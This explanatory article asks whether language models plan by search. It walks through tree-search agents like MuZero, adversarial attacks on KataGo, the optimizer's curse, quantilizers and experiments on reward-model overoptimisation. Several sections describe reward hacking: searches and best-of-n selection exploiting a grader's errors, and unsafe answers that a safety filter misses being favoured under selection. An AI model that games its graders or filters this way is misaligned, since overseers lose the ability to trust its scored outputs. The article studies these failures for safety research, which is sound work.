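# Whether language models plan by search, and what that means for adversarial robustness

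## Next-token predictors, planning agents and the argument about them

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go, instead simulates sequences of moves before it moves and scores the positions they lead to. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. A program that searches for high scores may find situations where the scoring is wrong and exploit the errors. If language models contain no such search, perhaps only their users look for their weak points. An online exchange in early 2023 developed this idea into an argument about which AI systems have to withstand attack, and from whom.

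### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Write a text as the sequence $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T)$. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This assumes nothing about language, since the rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences. The designer chooses to use a single network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, to estimate every factor. A network that does this is a next-token predictor.

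Training consists of showing the network text that people have already written and penalising it for surprise. The penalty, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token to which the network gave probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.61. An optimisation procedure nudges the parameters so that the loss falls, over a great many texts. Nobody rates the output at this stage, and the loss has no term for whether a text is true or what would happen if someone acted on it. A model whose whole training consists of reproducing recorded human behaviour like this, with no reward and no later reinforcement learning, is an imitation-only model. (Commercial chatbots are not imitation-only, because their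 developers go on to train them with rewards.)

To generate text, a program runs the network on the text so far, draws one token from the resulting probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. This loop never compares finished texts, so it can miss the most probable one. Suppose a message has two tokens. The first is "yes" with probability 0.6 or "no" with probability 0.4. After "yes", two continuations each have probability 0.5, while after "no", one continuation has probability 0.9. The most probable message then starts with "no" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for either message with "yes"), although "yes" is the more likely first token. To find that message, a program has to compute several continuations and compare their probabilities. The loop doesn't show whether the network makes such comparisons internally when it computes the probabilities for the next token.

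### Planning with a policy, a world model and a value function

Planning agents choose actions, so they are described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The agent is in some state $s$, such as a chess position, and takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a new state and a reward $r$, a number that measures success or failure. In chess, the reward is zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

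Around this the designer puts three components. The policy is the rule that goes from a state to an action, usually a network that outputs a probability for each action. The world model predicts what would follow from an action. The learned value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a state:

$$v(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \mid s\right]$$

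Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value is the agent's forecast of the rewards it will get from the environment, and this forecast can be wrong.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which gets both policy and value from one network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for every move, and $v$ estimates the outcome of the game. AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game, which determine the position each move produces. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), replaces the rules with a trained network that takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and returns the next internal state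 and a predicted reward. These internal states need not resemble a board, because training only requires that the policy, value and reward predicted from them be accurate.

Both programs plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree from the current state. Each branch is an action, and each node below the root is a state that an action would lead to. Every branch stores its number of visits $N$, the average value $Q$ found beyond it, and the probability $P$ that the policy gave it. Each simulation has four steps.

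1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the search follows at each node the action with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand.** The world model computes this new state, and the search adds it to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** The network gives the new state a value, and gives each action from there a probability.
4. **Back up.** The search passes the value back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average.

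The selection score in MuZero, which resembles AlphaZero's, is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{M}}{1+N_a}, \qquad C = c_1 + \ln\frac{M + 1 + c_2}{c_2}$$

where $Q_a$, $P_a$ and $N_a$ are the record of action $a$, and $M$ is the number of visits to all the actions at that node taken together. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions that the policy considers likely and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to that action accumulate. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so for a search of a few hundred simulations $C$ stays close to 1.25 and one can more or less ignore the logarithm.

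After a set number of simulations (MuZero used 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games), the agent uses visit counts to choose its real action. It either takes the most visited action or samples one with probability proportional to its visits. Because the search keeps returning to actions with a high average value, those actions end up with more visits. Once the environment has changed, the agent runs a new search.

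According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the network's two outputs reduce the search tree in different ways. The policy limits its breadth, because the search seldom tries moves with low probability, and the value function limits its depth, because its estimate replaces the rest of the game when playing to the end would take too much computation. Together they greatly reduce the search. In Silver and colleagues' experiments, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the champion conventional program, which it beat in a 100-game match without losing a game.

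The search also serves as a teacher. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game training adjusts the network so that its value estimates come closer to the actual result $z$ and its move probabilities come closer to the search's own visit distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the parameters small. Over time the policy absorbs some of what the search finds. On the Atari games, a fully trained MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, in effect using its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy had internalised the benefits of search.

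Search algorithms differ in how often they replace the value network's estimates with true results. When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, it uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate. MuZero uses the network's value everywhere in its tree, and its search can even continue past the end of a game, where training is meant to make the network keep predicting the same value. This did no visible harm in Go, where MuZero's learned model matched a perfect simulator even in searches of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than those it was trained with. On Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and scores slipped a little beyond that, presumably because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

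### A worked tree with one wrong value

A small example shows what a single error can do. In a two-move task, an agent first chooses A or B. After A it can play A1 or A2, and after B it can play B1 or B2. The true values of A1, A2, B1 and B2 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best plan is A followed by A1. The value network's only error is to rate B2 at 0.95 instead of 0.1. It rates the position after A at 0.6 and the position after B at 0.3, which is correct if the agent then plays its best second move.

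Let the policy give both options probability 0.5 at every choice, let there be no reward along the way and no discounting, break ties in favour of the option named first, and let the search take the network's word for how the task ends, as MuZero's does. The selection formula then produces this run of twelve simulations:

| Simulation | Path tried | Value backed up | Average for A (visits) | Average for B (visits) |
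|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | 0.60 (1) | none (0) |
| 2 and 3 | A, A1 | 0.60 | 0.60 (3) | none (0) |
| 4 | B | 0.30 | 0.60 (3) | 0.30 (1) |
| 5 | B, B1 | 0.30 | 0.60 (3) | 0.30 (2) |
| 6 | A, A1 | 0.60 | 0.60 (4) | 0.30 (2) |
| 7 | A, A2 | 0.40 | 0.56 (5) | 0.30 (2) |
| 8 | B, B2 | 0.95 | 0.56 (5) | 0.52 (3) |
| 9 to 12 | B, B2 | 0.95 | 0.56 (5) | 0.76 (7) |

The search correctly favours A for the first seven simulations. On the eighth, the exploration term sends it down B again, because B scores 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85 and A scores 0.56 + 0.28 = 0.84. This time it tries B2, and the network returns 0.95, which raises B's average from 0.30 to 0.52. Every later simulation returns to B2. B finishes with seven visits and A with five, so the agent plays B, which leads to an outcome worth 0.1 when it could have had 0.6. With the correct value for B2, the same twelve simulations give A nine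 visits and B three.

The search worked as designed. It spends its effort where the values are highest, and the highest value in this tree happened to be an error. No part of the agent aimed at a bad outcome. An equally large error in the other direction would not have changed the agent's choice. If the network had given B2 a value of −0.75 instead of 0.1, the agent would still have chosen A and then A1.

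### Adversarial inputs and two standards of robustness

An adversarial input is an input that someone or something selected because the system fails on it. In the familiar case, a human attacker alters an image until a classifier mislabels it, or rewords a request until a chatbot complies. But the definition doesn't require a person or malice. In the tree above, the search selected the outcome of B2, an input on which the value network fails. The search was selecting for a high value, not for failure, but when the highest value is a mistake, selecting for high value also selects for failure.

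Whether a flaw matters depends on how inputs reach the system. Let $e(x)$ be the size of the error on input $x$. Average-case robustness means that the expected error is small for inputs from some typical distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[e(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

Worst-case robustness means that the error is small on every input that an adversary could find:

$$\max_{x\in X} e(x) \le \varepsilon$$

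where $X$ is the set of inputs within the adversary's reach. A system that fails on one typical input in a million passes the first test easily. Someone who can draw ten million inputs at random and recognise a failure on sight will miss all the failures with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An attacker with a method for moving towards failures needs far fewer tries. The system is the same in both cases, and only the way of choosing inputs has changed.

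*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From*, a forum post on this problem, observes that breaking a security assumption means finding out that it was already false. More pressure therefore makes an agent more likely to end up where its value function is already flawed, rather than creating new flaws.

The danger of a flaw also depends on which component has it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay that the research organisation FAR.AI published in March 2023, discusses arrangements in which one machine-learning system helps to align another. It focuses mainly on vulnerability in the helper, since the main system can pick up the helper's mistakes during training. According to the essay, a main system that outsiders can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous if it were otherwise aligned. A value function that steers a search is in a position much like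 the helper's, because another process optimises against its output.

### The question of February 2023 and the answer to it

On February 9, 2023, a participant in an online AI safety forum asked why the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust at all. The participant defined powerful systems as those that would threaten humanity's existence if they were badly enough misaligned, and explicitly excluded the language models of the time. The participant disputed a common argument based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people optimise for it. According to this argument, a proxy for human goals that looks roughly adequate will fail under the enormous optimisation pressure of a powerful AI.

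The questioner could see who ChatGPT's adversaries were, because some of its roughly 100 million users were deliberately trying to get round its restrictions, but could not see who would attack a powerful system working on its developers' behalf. The questioner argued that if a system actively tries to break its own safety properties, its design has already failed, so the effort should go into not building it. (The questioner granted that a system which is safe only because it is too weak to break its safeguards will not stay safe as it grows stronger.) Competing AI systems would be real adversaries, but many of the researchers who made the Goodhart argument expected a single system to dominate. The remaining possibilities were processes inside the system and outside processes such as training, and the questioner had no convincing explanation of how either would produce adversarial pressure.

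One answer was that the agent's own planning module, which carries out the planning search, exploits errors in its value function. Designers give an agent a value function to rate outcomes and a planning module to find actions that lead to high values. If the value function gives very high values to some peculiar inputs that lead to behaviour people would call bad, the planning module will favour those inputs because it searches for the highest value. The answer's example was an agent with a value network, a network that proposes actions, a world model and Monte Carlo tree search, which is essentially MuZero's design. On this account, all the parts except the value network act together as a search for inputs that the value network overrates. Few designs have a component labelled "planning module", but according to the answer, most reinforcement-learning agents contain something that does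 the same job.

Another participant offered a comparison from tabletop games. A game master writes house rules, hoping for epic battles. The players notice that under these rules bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion combine into an enormous explosion, which ends the battles at once. The players bear the game master no ill will and find the loophole simply by optimising within the rules.

The answerer agreed with the questioner about language models, saying that they have no planning module and that their developer therefore needs adversarial robustness only because members of the public can send them hostile inputs. The answerer extended the point to Gato, a DeepMind model described in the answer as trained only to predict human actions, and would trust such a model on alignment as long as nobody fed it adversarial inputs. But the answerer expected a model that only predicts what a person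 would do to struggle with unfamiliar tasks and with going beyond human ability. The answerer could think of no design that might scale to strong general intelligence without searching for adversarial inputs to its own value function, and invited readers to propose one. The invitation led instead to a long dispute over whether an intelligent agent has to use its planning ability against its own values in this way.

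### The argument in six steps

The answer ran to a few paragraphs and did not number its claims. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. **Learned value functions are wrong on some inputs.** Training produces a value function that fits the situations it covered, and some other situations receive values far from what the designers would give them.
2. **A search that maximises a value function finds those inputs.** It looks for plans with the highest value, and an input with a wrongly high value is, to the search, an excellent plan.
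3. **A planning agent therefore needs values with worst-case robustness.** Being right about typical situations is not enough when the agent itself selects the situations.
4. **Language models have no such search.** They give probabilities for the next token, and no component generates alternative plans and picks the one with the highest value.
5. **Their adversarial inputs therefore come only from outside,** from users and from anyone else who can put text in front of them.
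6. **So only those properties of a language model that outsiders can attack need worst-case robustness, and an imitation-only model that nobody attacks can be trusted.** Trust here means confidence that the model will not do harm through misaligned goals. It does not mean that the model gets its facts right.

Steps 1 to 3 concern agents that plan, and steps 4 to 6 apply to language models the idea that internal adversarial pressure comes from a search over plans. Step 5 requires search to be the only source of that pressure. If there are others, a language model that doesn't search could still face adversarial inputs that no outsider wrote, such as inputs selected by its own training process. Step 4 is a claim about how a system works, and it can be true of a network on its own but false of a product that includes the network. The steps after it therefore depend on what counts as part of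 "the language model".

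## Why a search finds the errors in its value function

Step 1 of the argument is that learned value functions are badly wrong on some inputs. Evidence for this should be hard to find in Go, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human, they learn from an opponent that punishes mistakes, and the rules give them a perfect world model. If being right about typical positions made a value network right about all positions, we would expect to see it in Go.

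### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, which works much like AlphaZero, is the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas AlphaZero trains against itself. The attacker learned only from its own side of each game. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position and read the output, but they didn't need access to its parameters. The attacker started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so they first trained it against early versions of KataGo's network. They moved on to later versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo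 more and more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early and lost on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

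They repeated the procedure against the patched program, training a new attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99% for most of such a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

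KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was the developer's, tested on KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much ring-position training. The other two were the researchers' own. In one, they trained attacker and defender in alternation for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

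| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 1,000,000 | 82% of 50 games |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 10,000,000 | 72% of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |
| KataGo, May 2024, more of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
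| Defender after nine alternating rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first five rows are Wang and colleagues' results and the last three Tseng and colleagues'. Visits measure how much the tree search does before each move. At 4,096 the 2022 network is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. (With only 50 games, the 82% and 72% could each be off by ten points or so.)

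### How far search repaired the errors

So a value network can be excellent on average and still be confidently wrong about a whole family of positions that a novice could learn to judge. Training on examples corrected its judgment of the rings in those examples, but the network remained vulnerable to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, although people find all of these about equally easy to judge. After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play itself, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may gain little by exploring such positions. Step 1 holds, and even a developer who knows about a particular error can find it hard to remove.

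More search helped. The attacker's win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million, and the win rate of one attack on the nine-round defender fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. This makes sense in Go, where the rules determine exactly what each move does. A branch that reaches the capture ends in a position where the loss is plain, and the search passes that evaluation back up the tree. An agent that plans with a learned world model has no guarantee of finding the loss, because its model may be wrong about the same situation, so results from Go probably overstate how well search works as a remedy.

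This does not yet establish step 2, that a search maximising a value function will find the function's errors, because a separate program chose the positions. KataGo's search played some part, since it kept favouring moves towards positions that its network overrated. But people had used KataGo widely since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. The argument for step 2 has to show that a search finds such errors without an opponent leading it to them.

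### The optimizer's curse

Such a case exists in decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain values. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimated value $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where each error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average. The agent picks the option $i^*$ with the highest estimate. Call the option that is really best $b$. The winning estimate is never lower than the estimate for $b$, so

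$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The left side is what the agent expects to get, and the right side is what it actually gets. The two are equal only if the errors never change which option ranks highest. Each estimate is unbiased, but the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when it is overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

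In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap shrinks when the true values differ. The expected disappointment is 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart, according to a 2007 correction that replaced figures a faulty simulation had made too low. The optimizer's curse is therefore worst among options of nearly equal worth, which are common when a planner compares many small variations on one plan.

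It also grows with the number of options. Suppose that true worth $X$ and scoring error $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables and the agent sees only the score $S = X + \varepsilon$, which has variance 2. The expected top score among $n$ options is $\sqrt{2}$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normals. That comes to about 2.2 for 10 options, 3.5 for 100 and 5.4 for 10,000. Worth and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it. In general, for normal variables with mean zero,

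$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If the errors had four times the variance of the true worth, only a fifth of any high score would be real.

Half of the chosen option's estimated value is real, and that half rises from 1.1 with 10 options to 2.7 with 10,000. An agent that compares more plans overestimates its choice by more, but it also chooses a better plan. The curse alone is a reason to discount one's forecasts, not to demand worst-case robustness.

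Smith and Winkler propose doing this with Bayesian methods. In the example, the agent would halve every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. The choice changes only if some estimates are noisier than others, since the agent should then shrink the noisier ones more. To do so, it has to know how noisy each estimate is. A learned estimate of the noise can also be wrong, and a search over very many plans will tend to find plans that this error makes look better.

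### When errors have heavy tails

The comfortable result for normal errors depends on how fast large errors become rare. Take an option that is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and add an error to get its score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an option with score $s$ is worth 1 are the likelihood of an error of $s-1$ divided by the likelihood of an error of $s$:

$$\frac{P(X=1\mid s)}{P(X=0\mid s)} = \frac{p_\varepsilon(s-1)}{p_\varepsilon(s)}.$$

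For standard normal errors this ratio is $e^{s-1/2}$, which grows without limit. For Laplace errors with scale 1, whose density falls off as $e^{-|t|}$, it is $e$ at every score above 1. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, large errors become rare so slowly that the ratio falls back toward 1 as the score grows. The table gives the resulting probability that the option is worth 1.

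| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error ($t$, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If the value function's errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 is almost no evidence that an option is good, because a huge error is about as likely to inflate the score of a worthless option as that of a good one. Stronger selection improves the true value of the chosen option at first, but later reverses those gains.

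Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for cases where true worth has fixed limits and the errors don't depend on it. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected worth climbs to the maximum under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to that of a random pick under heavy-tailed errors. Their simulations with up to 512 candidates mostly matched the theory. The exceptions were the mildest heavy-tailed errors, where the winner's worth was still rising at 512 because the decline starts only with more candidates.

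Thin-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. The same paper shows that if errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst options, selecting harder can do worse than picking at random. The worst options then get most of the extreme scores because their scores are the noisiest. In one simulated case that failed this way, the scores still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time. A planning agent could easily be in this position, since its value function has had the least training on strange situations, which may be worse than familiar ones.

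KataGo's value estimates are chances of winning, so they can't exceed 1 or have a literal long tail, but this limit offers no protection. Gui and colleagues show that the outcome of picking the top-scored candidate depends only on the order of the scores. The risk therefore depends on how many of the top-ranked options are there because they were scored too high.

### One disaster in a million

An extreme case makes the role of search effort plain. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous and the value function scores it above all the others. A search that draws $N$ plans at random and takes the best one ends in disaster whenever the bad plan is among them, which has probability

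$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N.$$

For a hundred draws this is about 0.0001, and for ten thousand about 0.01. A search through every plan picks the disaster with certainty.

These are the odds for one decision. An agent that makes a hundred such decisions, with ten thousand fresh draws for each, has a 0.63 probability of encountering the disaster at least once.

Testing won't easily reveal the flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scoring functions lead to the same results except in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, the expected worth of the best of $N$ candidates differs between them by at most $N\delta$ times the range of possible worth. A trial with 256 candidates therefore gives almost no information about the top millionth.

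Real planners don't draw plans at random. Tree search returns to plans that have scored well, so if the plans near the disastrous one also score a little too high, they can lead the search to it in far fewer than a million tries. If the error is isolated, the nearby scores give no such guidance. The policy can also make the error harder to find by giving a low probability to the actions that lead there. Step 2's claim that "a search finds those inputs" is strictly true only of an exhaustive search. Any other search finds them with a probability that depends on how many candidates it considers and where it gets them.

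### Where the candidates come from

In the long dispute that followed the 2023 answer, one participant gave a good example of the second factor. It involves a weak face classifier that gives absurdly high scores to some meaningless patterns. A generator trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 images, and the search keeps the five that the classifier scores highest. The participant bet that all five would still show faces. The generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture, so the classifier almost never gets to score the patterns that fool it. A search over all possible arrangements of pixels would have found them.

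Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment, but the other side agreed with the prediction and drew a different conclusion from it. Choosing one image in 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection. With enough selection, even a good generator must yield an image that fools the classifier. The method is safe only below that threshold, which nobody knows in advance.

Picking the highest-scored of $n$ samples is called best-of-$n$ selection, and one can calculate how far it moves the output away from the generator's ordinary behaviour. Let $u$ be a sample's rank among everything the generator might produce, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For a single sample every $u$ is equally likely. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. (With $n = 64$, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1%.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how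 much likelier the selection has made the output it returns, is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

provided no two scores tie. It comes to 1.4 for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 8.2 for $n=10{,}000$. Squaring the number of samples only about doubles the logarithm, so by this measure best-of-$n$ stays near the generator even when $n$ is large.

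For rare disasters, a cruder bound is more useful. Best-of-$n$ can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw, because the output must first appear among the $n$ samples. A search that can construct any plan has no such limit.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent built around a ceiling of this sort, the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as a model of what a person would do, and a fraction $q$. The quantilizer ranks actions by score and then draws at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

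$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. With $q = 0.01$, the one-in-a-million disaster has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each decision, even though it has the highest score. But the quantilizer is a weaker optimiser. In the example with normal errors, it gets an average true worth of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000.

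All of this depends on the base distribution $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ spreads its probability evenly over every possible sequence of actions, most sequences achieve nothing, and errors in the value function may explain most of the few high scores. The bound also weakens over a series of choices. Quantilizing ten successive actions separately at $q = 0.01$ can make a particular sequence $100^{10}$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$, which makes the guarantee useless. One has to quantilize whole plans instead, which requires a trustworthy distribution over them. Some participants in the dispute went further and argued that a sensible agent wouldn't search for the highest-scored plan at all.

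### Experiments with over-optimised reward models

Most measurements of how selection behaves with a learned grader come from language models. The grader is usually a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train and check smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they selected answers by the proxy's score and looked up the gold scores of the selected answers.

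The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score under best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the other common way of using a grader, produced a rise and fall of a slightly different shape.

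Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true score would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep giving higher scores for length well past the point where it helps. Step 2 describes the same mechanism, with the planning module in place of best-of-$n$. Unexpectedly, the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same for answers from a model with 6 billion parameters as for answers from one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable generator did not widen the gap. That comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

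### Selection at run time, 2025 and 2026

Later work asks how much selection a given grader can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. They varied $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain over the original model is at most

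$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. When $K$ goes beyond the second term, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Since best-of-$n$ has a divergence of about $\ln n$, the number of candidates worth comparing should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

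In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as the square root of $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. If the square root is right, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion, for example. More training data lets a search go further before the grader fails, but making a grader safe against a strong search this way would take a very large amount of data.

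Selection rarely went wrong in tests of reward models that people actually use. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, and four reward models chose among them. When the reward models saw the question along with the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. The one clear failure came from a reward model that saw only the answers to the harder set. Its choices were best with 4 candidates, and by 256 the share of correct answers had dropped by six percentage points. The decline was no longer significant when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been, which suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed more than the missing information. They also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data with 32 answers per question.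 Failures were rare, and all occurred in code generation. Samples of 32 and 256 answers are tiny next to a tree search with thousands of simulations per move, and by Gui and colleagues' own theorem they can't reveal errors much further up the ranking.

For graders that do fail, one remedy is to stop early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection must lower the true reward, and presents HedgeTune, a procedure for estimating how much selection to use. Adding a second grader is a limited remedy. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), a learned safety filter discards the answers it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. If the unsafe answers that the filter misses also score well on reward, selection favours them, so unsafe answers can be frequent in the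 final output even when the filter errs only occasionally.

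## Whether an agent must search against its own values

According to step 3, a planning agent needs values with worst-case robustness, because its own search will find their errors. Some researchers agree that learned values contain errors and that a hard enough search will find them, but they reject this conclusion. They think it holds for only one of the ways to build a planner.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for this view in a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. The participants in the 2023 exchange argued over the same question at length.

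### Pursuing a grade and having values

Turner criticises an arrangement he calls grader optimisation. One part of an agent, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, scores them. The agent is a grader optimiser if the actor's main or only aim is to raise the score. Suppose its designers want diamonds, so they give it a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield. The actor wants high estimates, and it values diamonds only as a way to get them. It would therefore prefer a plan that makes the grader return an enormous, mistaken estimate to one that would produce many diamonds but receive a lower estimate.

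This definition leaves out a lot of ordinary planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader but isn't a grader optimiser. That person would become one if their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, because they would then have reason to seek out anything that inflated their ratings. Turner also doesn't object to using graders in training, since a developer can reward an agent according to a grader's scores without creating an agent that pursues scores.

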